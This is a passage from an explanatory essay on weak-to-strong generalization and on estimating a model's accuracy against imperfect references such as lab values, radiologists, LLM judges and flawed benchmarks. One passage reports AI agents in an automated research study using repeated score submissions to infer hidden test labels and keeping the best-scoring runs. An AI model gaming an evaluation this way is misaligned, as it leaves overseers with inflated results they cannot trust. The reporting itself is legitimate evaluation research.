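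The number of labels can matter even when the student has no advantage over its teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), the student and teacher are the same kind of linear regression, and the student fits the teacher's labels exactly. With few labels, the student can't reproduce everything in the teacher's equation, and under some conditions it loses more of the teacher's error than of the useful signal. The student is then better than the teacher only for an intermediate number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models: with enough teacher labels, the student was no longer better than the teacher. But in Zeinalpour and Najafi's second model, where the student's size was the limiting factor, more labels helped.

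Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what the student learns before it sees any labels. They tested hundreds of intermediate versions of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, and found that the students beat their supervisors only later in pretraining. In the accompanying theory, the student improves at first and then stops at a level set by the supervisor's bias. Yao and colleagues call pretraining essential for language models to beat their supervisors, but they accept that other models can do so without it, as linear regressions can.

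### Replications and failures

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the experiment with openly available models, using 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 of the language tasks. The researchers wanted to explain how a student with 60 per cent accuracy could reach 75 per cent after learning from a supervisor with 70 per cent. They attribute the gain to differences in what the two models have learned. If the models' mistakes were independent, at least one model would be right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88 per cent of questions, so 75 per cent is achievable. Li and Cai cite this study as evidence that the gain depends on how the models complement each other, not only on their accuracy.

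A more recent test shows that the problem remained hard for people and that good results can easily mislead. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a supervisor with about 0.5 billion parameters and a student with about 4 billion. On a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents then worked for five days and found methods that recovered up to 97 per cent.

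The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit answers as often as they liked and see the score. The scores depend on the correct labels and so gave the agents information about them. Some agents used the scores to work out the labels of individual test questions, and others trained many versions of a model and kept the one with the best score. However, the best method also worked on new mathematics and programming tasks, so the result was not just an artefact of the scoring. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the student's own judgements were much weaker.

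One of the methods makes the role of outside knowledge explicit. It estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of question, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the student gives answer A a 90 per cent chance of being better, the supervisor chooses B, and the supervisor is wrong 30 per cent of the time on such questions. The odds for A are then 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, which is a probability of 79 per cent. If the student had given A and B equal chances, the method would have chosen B, with a probability of 70 per cent.

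This method recovered 78 per cent of the gap in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger production model, accuracy improved by only half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

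None of these results contradicts the argument that a model can't get more information about the truth from its labels than the labels contain. If K stands for everything else that the model has learned, the limit becomes

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; L, K)

where T is the truth, L the labels and M the model's answers, as before. The right-hand side is at least as large as I(T; L), and it is larger whenever K adds something that the labels lack. In the AlexNet experiment, K came from photographs without labels. They showed the network which images resemble one another, which made some of AlexNet's mistakes look like exceptions. For the language models, K came from huge amounts of text. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that this text included questions similar to the science questions in their tests.

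Replacing the weak model with a human expert makes the comparison less favourable. People wrote most of the text used for pretraining, so models may be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic about learning from humans. A model pretrained on old radiology reports may have read thousands that overstated the size of ragged tumours by 2 mm. What it learned from those reports would then contain the same error as the labels, and combining the two would not remove it.

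## What does disagreement with an imperfect reference measure?

Burns and colleagues could tell that their students were more accurate than the supervisors because they had the correct labels. A hospital or a grain laboratory usually has only imperfect reference values, like those used to calibrate the model. When it tests the model against them, it measures disagreement, which comes from errors in both the model and the reference. If it knows how large the reference's errors are, it can often work out how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

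### Subtracting the reference's error

Suppose a model's output for a wheat sample is wrong by d and the laboratory's value is wrong by e. The true value cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference is d − e, and its square is d² − 2de + e². If the two errors are independent and the laboratory's averages zero, the middle term averages zero over many samples. What remains is

apparent error² = true error² + reference error²

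where each error is the square root of an average square. The laboratory can measure the apparent error directly and estimate the reference error by repeating some analyses. Subtraction then gives the model's true error:

true error = √(apparent error² − reference error²)

For example, if the predictions differ from the laboratory's values by 0.25 percentage points and the laboratory's own error is 0.20 points, the model's true error is √(0.0625 − 0.04) = 0.15 points. The model is therefore more accurate than the laboratory, even though its apparent error of 0.25 points is larger than the laboratory's error. In general, a model is more accurate than a single reference reading if its apparent error is less than √2 (about 1.41) times the reference error.

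Faber, Schreutelkamp and Vedder describe the extreme case of a perfect model, whose apparent error comes entirely from the laboratory. The correction matters less when the reference is good. With a reference error of 0.05 points, it lowers an apparent error of 0.25 to 0.245. *True Accuracy of near Infrared Spectroscopy* likewise reports that the correction becomes more important as the reference data become less precise.

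The correction can't detect a bias that the model has learned from the laboratory. If both read 0.5 points too high, the 0.5 cancels in the difference between them, and the apparent error is still 0.25. The model's real error would then be √(0.5² + 0.15²) = 0.52 points and the laboratory's √(0.5² + 0.20²) = 0.54. The model is still more accurate than the laboratory, but the corrected error of 0.15 is far too low.

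The test samples must also be new, because a fitted equation partly follows the random errors in its own calibration values. On the calibration samples, the model's errors are therefore correlated with the laboratory's, and the squared apparent error is m² + s²(1 − p/n), in the notation used earlier for wheat. With 20 samples, eight parameters, s = 0.5 and m = 0.3, the apparent error is 0.49 points. This is smaller than the laboratory's error, so subtracting the laboratory's squared error from the squared apparent error would give a negative number, although the model's true error on those samples is 0.44 points.

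Even with new samples, the result depends heavily on the estimated reference error. The next table keeps the apparent error at 0.25 points.

| Reference error assumed (points) | Model's error after correction (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.26 | No solution |

Overstating the laboratory's error therefore makes the model look more accurate than it is, as Faber and his co-authors warn. They also note that imprecise estimates can make the apparent error smaller than the reference error, as in the last row, in which case no correction is possible.

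A laboratory can overstate the error in the reference values if it takes the figure from a trial in which many laboratories analysed the same wheat. That figure includes differences between laboratories, which add a constant bias but no scatter when all the test values come from one laboratory. A laboratory can also understate the error if it estimates it from repeat analyses on one afternoon, when the test values come from many days and technicians.

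### Twenty-six wheat samples

Faber and colleagues used the correction to estimate a separate error for each prediction in a wheat dataset that T. Fearn had published in 1983. There were 24 samples for calibration and 26 for testing. Each had a protein value from the Kjeldahl method, a standard chemical analysis with an estimated standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and infrared readings at six wavelengths. For each test sample they calculated

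√[(1 + h) × SEC² − s²]

where h is the sample's leverage, s is the standard deviation of the Kjeldahl values, and SEC is the model's apparent error on the calibration samples, adjusted for the number of parameters. The first term is the squared apparent error to expect for that sample, so this is the same subtraction as before.

The result was below 0.2 for 21 of the 26 test samples, so the model's predictions for those samples were estimated to be more precise than the Kjeldahl values. For test sample 5, the prediction was estimated to be almost twice as precise.

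All 26 estimates use the same values of SEC and s and differ only in leverage, so an error in either value would affect all of them, and these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. For sample 5, the estimated error of about 0.1 points implies a squared apparent error of about 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If the Kjeldahl method's real standard deviation were 0.15 points instead of 0.2, the error of that prediction would be √(0.05 − 0.0225), or about 0.17 points, which would make even sample 5's prediction less precise than its Kjeldahl value.

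Faber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check their claim directly, because the true protein contents are unknown. They tested it indirectly by using each prediction's apparent error to draw a 95 per cent interval around it, then counting how many Kjeldahl values fell outside. Of the 26 values, they expected about one to fall outside and found two, one of them only just.

The good fit of the intervals supports the estimate of the total disagreement, but not the way they divided it between the laboratory and the model. The intervals depend only on the apparent error, so they would have fitted equally well if the laboratory's error had been smaller and the model's error larger to match. The conclusion that the model beat the laboratory depends on the figure of 0.2 points. In experiments with added noise, by contrast, researchers know the size of the added error because they chose it.

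### Agreement between two-class labels

For labels such as "disease" and "no disease", the usual score is the share of cases in which the model agrees with the reference. Let a be the model's accuracy and q the reference's accuracy. If their mistakes are independent, subtracting Angluin and Laird's disagreement rate from 1 gives

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

where the last term counts the cases in which both are wrong. Suppose the reference is right in 90 per cent of cases.

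| Model | True accuracy (%) | Agreement with the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100 | 90 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 97 | 87.6 |
| Makes independent mistakes | 90 | 82 |
| Copies every answer in the reference | 90 | 100 |

A hospital that chose the model with the highest score would choose the one that copies every mistake in the reference. It would also think that the 97 per cent accurate model was less accurate than the reference, because the model's agreement score of 87.6 per cent is lower than the reference's accuracy of 90 per cent.

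To see how strongly the score rewards imitation, let c be the share of cases in which the model and the reference are both wrong. Then, whether or not the mistakes are independent,

agreement = a + q − 1 + 2c

If the model's accuracy stays the same, each extra percentage point of mistakes it shares with the reference raises its score by two points. One point comes from matching the reference's mistakes. The other comes from making fewer mistakes where the reference is right, since the model's total number of mistakes hasn't changed. If the reference is 90 per cent accurate, a model that is 95 per cent accurate can score anywhere from 85 per cent, if it shares none of the reference's mistakes, to 95 per cent, if the reference shares all of the model's mistakes.

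A very high score can therefore be evidence that a model has copied the reference's mistakes, as it was for the students that agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. A model that scores 97 per cent against this reference must have repeated the reference's mistakes in at least 7 per cent of cases.

A model and its test labels are likely to share mistakes when the same group of experts labels both the training and test images. Engineers who compare versions of a model on such a test may then keep the version that has learned more of the experts' errors.

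Random mistakes in the reference instead make good and bad models look more alike, just as noisy training labels shrink the gaps between classifiers.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, found this pattern in chest X-rays. They used 500 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection, with the majority verdict of five radiologists as the reference. Three other radiologists who read the same images averaged 95 per cent accuracy where the panel was unanimous or nearly so, and 63 per cent where it had split three to two, close to the 60 per cent expected from such a split.

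The split cases hid large differences between the radiologists and general-purpose AI models. Elangovan and colleagues scored both with F1, which is 1 when a reader finds every case and raises no false alarms. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66 over all the images, but the radiologists were ahead by 0.35 on the images where the panel agreed. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the images where the panel agreed, more than 0.22 above two of the models. On the split images, they scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76.

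Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the experts agreed, especially when overall performance is below 80 per cent. This helps show whether a model fails on clear cases. But experts tend to agree on easy images, so such a test can miss a model's advantage on difficult ones.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

If someone knows how often the reference is wrong, they can solve the first agreement formula for the model's accuracy:

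a = (agreement + q − 1)/(2q − 1)

With q at 90 per cent, a score of 87.6 per cent gives (0.876 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.97, which is correct. The model that copies every reference label scores 100 per cent, and the formula gives 0.9/0.8, or 112.5 per cent. An impossible result like this shows that the model's mistakes weren't independent of the reference's. A model that copies only some of the reference's mistakes can produce a believable accuracy estimate that is still too high.

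References often make one kind of mistake more than the other, which requires two error rates. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, consider a language model that judges whether another model's answers are correct. Let u be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the tested model has accuracy a, then

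share accepted = ua + f(1 − a)

a = (share accepted − f)/(u − f)

Choi and colleagues relate this to a method that Rogan and Gladen described in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepts 82 per cent of the tested model's answers, the model's accuracy is (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), or 80 per cent.

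The correction works badly when u and f are close. If the judge accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, u − f would be only 0.10, and an error of one point in the share accepted would change the estimated accuracy by ten points. Errors in the estimates of u and f are also magnified, and collecting more verdicts from the judge doesn't reduce them.

A judge can have this weakness and still seem accurate. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers. But GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5 per cent of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well.

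The error rates usually come from people who carefully check a sample of answers. Those people could instead check the tested model's answers directly, without a judge. Choi and colleagues compared these options for 56 pairs of judge and tested model. The judge reduced the number of human checks needed for the same precision in only 6 pairs. Using Claude Sonnet 5 to judge GPT-5.5 would have required about four times as many human checks as using no judge. On a second benchmark, which includes images, the judge saved no human checks for any pair.

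Their comparison favours the judge in one respect, because it assumes that people can obtain the right numbers of correct and wrong answers without extra checking. The method also assumes that the checked answers are typical of the rest. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the tested model will accept more of that model's wrong answers than of another model's, so error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Some methods don't need a known error rate, but they require other assumptions or evidence.

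### Ceilings on benchmark scores

The agreement formula changes when a question has many possible answers. If the answer is a twelve-digit number, a wrong model and a wrong answer key will almost never match by chance, so agreement is about aq. Since a can't exceed 1, a model that hasn't copied the key can't be expected to score more than q, which is the label-noise ceiling described earlier.

The ceiling of 97.1 per cent in *TamilEOT* is a weighted average of label accuracy on two parts of the test set. Two ways of labelling the telephone clips agreed on 62.3 per cent of the set, and the listener's checks put the accuracy of the final labels there at 99.3 per cent. On the rest, where the two methods disagreed, the accuracy was 93.5 per cent. The listener made three mistakes, which were found because the labels from seven audio models all differed from the listener's on those clips. Listening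 again showed that the models were right.

Similar problems emerged in 2026 in prominent mathematics and programming benchmarks. These cases show how a faulty reference distorts the scores of capable models. They don't show whether a model can be more accurate than its training labels, because the benchmarks' answer keys and tests are used to score models, not to train them.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts for the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the test in *FrontierMath* and reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI reported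 that it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42 per cent.

Some of the errors had turned correct answers into failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a faulty grading program in Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. After Epoch AI fixed it, the regraded answers of GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 counted as correct. In a public sample problem, the mistake was in the problem statement. Several models gave 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as stated but didn't match the key. Besiroglu and colleagues had designed the problems so that guessing would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. There is good reason to check the key when several models give the same long number and it differs from the key, although the models could also have made the same mistake.

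The corrections may have raised scores a lot. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" setting a score of 17 per cent (8 of 48 problems) on the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 32 per cent on the corrected version. Removing seven problems could have raised the score to 20 per cent at most. Much of the remaining rise probably came from correcting other problems, but the comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different settings.

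### Software tests that reject correct solutions

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a real software fault and has to fix the program's code. The reference is a set of automated tests, many of them written for the original programmer's fix. Three engineers reviewed each of the 500 problems before OpenAI included it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent.

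The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, are faulty. If nobody could solve these without knowing the original fix, a model that didn't know the fixes could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these needed an option called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details of the release in which that option appeared.

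OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, so they had evidently seen this material in training. A model that remembers the original programmer's choices can pass tests that reject other correct solutions, even if no engineer fitted it to those tests. Similarly, a model that copies a reference's mistakes agrees with the reference more often. The review covered only problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tests that accept wrong solutions.

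OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated analysis followed by human review found 200 of the test's 731 tasks to be broken, while a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, yet the best model passed 80.3 per cent of all the tasks.

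Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions pass. Excluding tasks where this was the main fault, 23 to 25 per cent of the test had other faults, so a model that never passed a task with those other faults could score at most 75 to 77 per cent. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some of them, whether by guessing what the tests required, inferring it from nearby code or already knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable, some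 because the tests required the exact class names that the original programmers had chosen.

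## How can a model be shown to be more accurate than its reference?

OpenAI found many of SWE-bench Verified's faults by re-examining the problems that a model had often failed. A hospital can likewise re-examine the scans on which its model and its radiologists disagree, but it needs some way of deciding who was right. The amount of disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate. According to the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect one whether the new test is better or worse, and no statistical method can distinguish the two cases. *Framework for the evaluation of new tests for tuberculosis infection* ranks agreement with the existing test as the lowest level of evidence. It recommends such studies only for tests expected to be more convenient, not more accurate.

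### Finding an umpire

The most direct solution is to measure the truth with a better method, such as a biopsy, and score both the model and the radiologists against it. Biopsies are too risky and expensive to perform on everyone, but the hospital may not need them for everyone. Where the model and the radiologist agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases can't make one more accurate than the other. If there are only two possible diagnoses, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Therefore

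model's accuracy − radiologist's accuracy = (disagreements where the model is right − disagreements where the radiologist is right)/all cases

In an invented example from the FDA's guidance, a new test and an older one disagree about 9 of 220 people, and a reference standard shows that the new test is right about 8 of the 9. The new test is therefore right about seven more people than the older one, which makes it 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points, more accurate. Checking all 220 people gives the same difference, since the new test is right about 212 of them and the older test about 205. Nine disagreements are not many, but if the tests were equally accurate, a split of eight to one or more, in either direction, would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

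Often there is no perfect method for checking even the cases where the model and the reference disagree. Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, argue that a "fair umpire" is enough, meaning a test that can distinguish diseased from healthy people, though imperfectly, and isn't biased towards either of the tests being compared.

To see why an imperfect umpire can work, suppose the model is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, and the umpire picks the right side 80 per cent of the time, whichever side that is. The umpire then favours the model in

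0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

cases. The model's lead shrinks from 40 cases to 24, but it is still ahead. Any umpire that is right more than half of the time, and equally often for both sides, will favour the more accurate side if there are enough disagreements.

An unfair umpire can reverse the result. Suppose the hospital asks another radiologist who had the same training as the first and makes many of the same mistakes. She picks the right side in 90 per cent of the disagreements where her colleague was right, but in only 40 per cent of those where the model was right. She favours the model in 0.4 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 31 of the 100 cases, so the model appears much worse than the radiologist even though it was right in 70. A senior clinician can be an unfair umpire too. In a review of methods for estimating observers' errors, Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always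 right, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else.

### Using what happens to the patients

According to Glasziou and colleagues, an umpire can also be the patient's later health, response to treatment, or exposure to a known cause of the disease. These independent criteria can be informative about a group even when they provide little information about any one patient.

For example, suppose the model alone flags 200 patients and the radiologists alone flag another 200. Over the next five years, 12 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second develop symptoms. If symptoms appear in 22 per cent of people who had the disease when they were scanned and in 2 per cent of people who didn't, the share p of the first group with the disease satisfies

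0.22p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.12

which gives 50 per cent. The same calculation gives 15 per cent for the second group. The model was therefore right about 100 patients in the first group and, since it cleared everyone in the second, about 170 there. That makes 270 of the 400 disagreements.

Because the groups are the same size, the hospital could have reached the same conclusion without the 22 and 2 per cent figures, knowing only that more of the model's patients became ill. It would need those figures if the groups were very different sizes, because a model can find more disease just by flagging far more people.

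Treatment can make later outcomes an unfair test. If it prevents the predicted outcome, a correct warning can look like a false alarm, as with the social worker's visits. The radiologists' patients were probably treated, so this error favours the model. Tissue removed before treatment would provide a fairer test.

Glasziou and colleagues proposed judging tests by the clinical consequences of using them, which doesn't require a perfect reference. A model that overlooks tumours too slow-growing to do harm might spare patients unnecessary surgery and so lead to better outcomes, even though it misses more tumours. Better outcomes would be a good reason to use the model, but they would not show that it detects tumours more accurately.

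Medicine has no agreed procedure for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (2026), screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new reference standard. Six of these established one for a particular condition, five of them by combining several tests. White and colleagues propose first defining what the standard is for, then showing that the current one is imperfect, comparing the candidates, and finally deciding whether a change would improve patients' care. They call for formal guidance on each step.

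### Why the agreements need checking too

Re-examining the cases where a model and its reference disagree can show that the model is more accurate than the reference, but not how accurate it is. Confusing the two led to a long dispute among microbiologists.

Newer tests for chlamydia, which amplify the bacterium's genetic material, can detect infections that the older method of growing the bacteria misses. A study that treats the older method as correct counts these detections as false alarms. Green, Black and Johnson describe a common remedy called discrepant analysis. Researchers run further tests on specimens that were positive only on the new test, reclassify the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. Critics including Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, objected that the procedure is inherently biased.

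The FDA's example shows the size of the bias.

| | Compared with the older test (%) | After revising the disagreements (%) | Compared with the truth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People classified correctly by the new test | 95.9 | 99.5 | 96.4 |
| Sensitivity | 90.9 | 97.8 | 86.3 |
| Specificity | 97.2 | 100 | 99.4 |

The two tests agreed about 211 people, but both were wrong about seven of them, including six who had the disease. Nobody rechecked those seven, so they counted as correct. Revising only the disagreements can add agreements but can't remove any, so the new test's score can't fall. The FDA remarks that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the score. With nine disagreements, it would rise from 95.9 to about 98 per cent on average.

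The bias is likely to be larger for a model trained on the reference, because the model will share more of the reference's mistakes. But the unchecked mistakes raise both scores equally, so the comparison is sound even though both scores are too high. In the example, revision adds seven people to each test's count of correct results, so the new test is still ahead by seven.

The FDA is more cautious and says that checking the disagreements shows which test is right more often, but not by how much. This is true for sensitivity and specificity, because calculating those differences requires knowing how many people have the disease. It is also true for any other population. But for overall accuracy among the same 220 people, the counts give the exact difference.

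The FDA recommends also checking a random sample of the agreements to estimate the accuracy itself. If researchers checked 60 of the 211 agreements, they would expect to find about two shared mistakes, which they could scale up to seven for the full set. With so few mistakes, the estimate would be rough.

The reference must also be independent of the model. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, a study of a test for respiratory viruses, partly broke this rule. The researchers retested only the samples on which two tests disagreed and used the majority of the three results as the reference for scoring both original tests, so each test's own result helped determine whether it was counted as correct.

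The same problem can arise when an expert panel settles the diagnosis after seeing the model's answer. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* reports that 97 of 318 studies with an expert panel as the reference tested a software tool. Across all kinds of test, the median study had 139 participants. If a model and a radiologist disagreed on 5 per cent of them, the comparison would depend on about seven people.

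### Inferring accuracy from three sets of answers

Statisticians have also tried to compare models with experts without a more accurate reference to check both against. If two radiologists often disagree with each other but each usually agrees with the model, the simplest explanation is that the radiologists make more mistakes than the model.

To turn this into numbers, suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and two readers with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes. By the earlier formula for agreement with a reference, they agree on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. Subtracting the share on which they disagree gives

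agreement − disagreement = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Now suppose two radiologists agree on 74.5 per cent of scans, and the model agrees with each of them on 81.5 per cent. If the radiologists are equally accurate,

(2p − 1)² = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

so 2p − 1 is 0.7 and each radiologist is right 85 per cent of the time. For the model,

0.7 × (2q − 1) = 0.815 − 0.185 = 0.63

so 2q − 1 is 0.9 and the model is right 95 per cent of the time. Nobody had to find out the true diagnosis of a single patient. (The equations have another solution, in which the radiologists are right 15 per cent of the time and the model 5 per cent. Choosing between the solutions requires assuming that the readers do better than chance.)

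Real readers usually have different rates of missed disease and false alarms, so each reader has two unknown error rates. The share of patients with the disease is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns for three readers. Three readers' answers can form eight patterns. Because the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, they provide seven independent numbers, just enough for the seven unknowns. Two readers are too few, because they give five unknowns but only three independent numbers.

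*Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if researchers apply both in two populations that differ in how common the disease is. This gives six independent numbers for six unknowns. Dawid and Skene had published a method for any number of clinicians and categories in 1979. It estimates each patient's probable diagnosis from the clinicians' answers, uses these diagnoses to estimate each clinician's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Tanno and colleagues later used a version of this idea when they fitted confusion matrices together with an image classifier.

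Statisticians call these methods latent class analysis because the true class is latent, or hidden. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the assumptions behind Hui and Walter's approach. The approach needs at least two populations. The tests must be equally sensitive and specific in all of them, and their errors must be independent for patients with the same true diagnosis. Sensitivity might differ between a cancer clinic and a screening programme, because the clinic's patients have larger tumours, which are easier to see.

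### When the model shares the experts' mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for a model trained on experts' labels. In the following example, the two radiologists and the model read 8,000 scans. The number of scans in each row follows from the agreement rates of 74.5 and 81.5 per cent. The other columns show how often the model is right in two situations.

| Pattern of answers | Number of scans | Model right, if errors are independent | Model right, if it has learned the radiologists' shared errors |
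|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 5,500 | 5,491 | 4,920 |
| One radiologist differs from the other two | 2,040 | 1,938 | 1,480 |
| The model differs from both radiologists | 460 | 171 | 0 |
| Total | 8,000 | 7,600 (95%) | 6,400 (80%) |

In the last column, the model is wrong on every scan that both radiologists misread. The radiologists are also right about 6,400 scans each, so the model is no more accurate than they are. Yet the hospital would see the same answers as in the other situation and calculate the same 95 per cent for the model. Reading more scans would make that figure more precise, but it would still be wrong.

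A radiologist who disagrees with both the model and a colleague is right 5 per cent of the time if errors are independent and 27 per cent of the time if they are shared. Biopsies of a modest number of the patients in these disagreements would therefore show which kind of error is present. The hospital could also biopsy some patients about whom all three agreed, since 580 of those 5,500 answers are wrong if errors are shared and only 9 if they are independent.

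Shared errors don't always favour the model. By the formula, 2q − 1 for the model is

(its agreement with a radiologist minus its disagreement) / √(the radiologists' agreement with each other minus their disagreement)

If something misleads both radiologists but not the model, such as the incorrect referral letters in an earlier example, the radiologists agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. This raises the denominator and makes the model look less accurate than it is. Errors that the model shares with the radiologists raise the numerator and make the model look more accurate. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) studied how such dependence distorts the estimates.

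Statisticians can include dependence between errors in their equations, but this adds unknowns and assumptions that are difficult to check. The FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy, and it recommends reporting results under a range of models and assumptions. A better solution is to choose sources whose errors have different causes. The errors of an image model, a blood test and a physical examination are more likely to be independent than those of a model and two of the radiologists who labelled its training images.

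### Limits instead of estimates

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu et al.) makes weaker assumptions and calculates only limits on accuracy, an upper limit for the average annotator and a lower limit for the model. It certifies the model as more accurate than the average annotator if the model's lower limit is above the annotator's upper limit.

For the upper limit, they assume that when one annotator is right about a case, the others are at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible because some cases are easier than others. If each annotator has accuracy p, two of them are both right at least p² of the time. They also agree whenever they make the same mistake, so

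p² ≤ pairwise agreement

and p is at most the square root of the agreement. If pairs of annotators agree 80 per cent of the time, their accuracy is at most √0.8, or about 89 per cent.

The proof is more complicated when annotators differ in accuracy. The limit that Xu and colleagues prove for this general case counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, so it is higher when there are fewer annotators. If annotators agree with each other 80 per cent of the time, the limit is 91.7 per cent for five annotators and 93.1 per cent for three. A model with a lower limit of 92 per cent would therefore pass with five annotators but not with three, although it would pass the simpler square-root test in both cases.

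A different argument gives a limit that needs no assumption about how errors are related. Whenever two annotators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree 20 per cent of the time, their error rates add up to at least 20 per cent, so their average error rate is at least 10 per cent and their average accuracy is at most 90 per cent. In general,

average accuracy ≤ (1 + pairwise agreement)/2

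At 80 per cent agreement, this is stricter than the limit Xu and colleagues prove for any panel of fewer than 20 annotators. The 92 per cent model would pass even with three annotators.

The lower limit on the model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. This limit also requires assuming that when the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. The agreement rate overstates the model's accuracy when the model and the combined label share a wrong answer, and understates it when only the model is right. Under the assumption, the understatement is at least as large as the overstatement, so the model's accuracy is at least its agreement rate.

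A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can violate the assumption, which Xu and colleagues call mild because even random guessing satisfies it. Such a model can be worse than random guessing on the cases where the annotators are wrong.

In the earlier example, experts were right on 90 per cent of easy cases and 30 per cent of hard ones, and 30 per cent of cases were hard. A model that always gave their most common answer was slightly less accurate than they were. If the experts err independently within each type of case, two of them agree on 74.8 per cent of cases, and the model agrees with a majority vote of five on 94.5 per cent.

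| | Limit according to the method (%) | True accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | At most 86.5 | 72 |
| Model | At least 94.5 | 70 |

The method certifies the model by a wide margin even though it is less accurate. The experts' limit is correct, since 72 is below 86.5, but the model's limit is incorrect. The model is wrong about a hard case whenever the majority is.

### Results on language tasks

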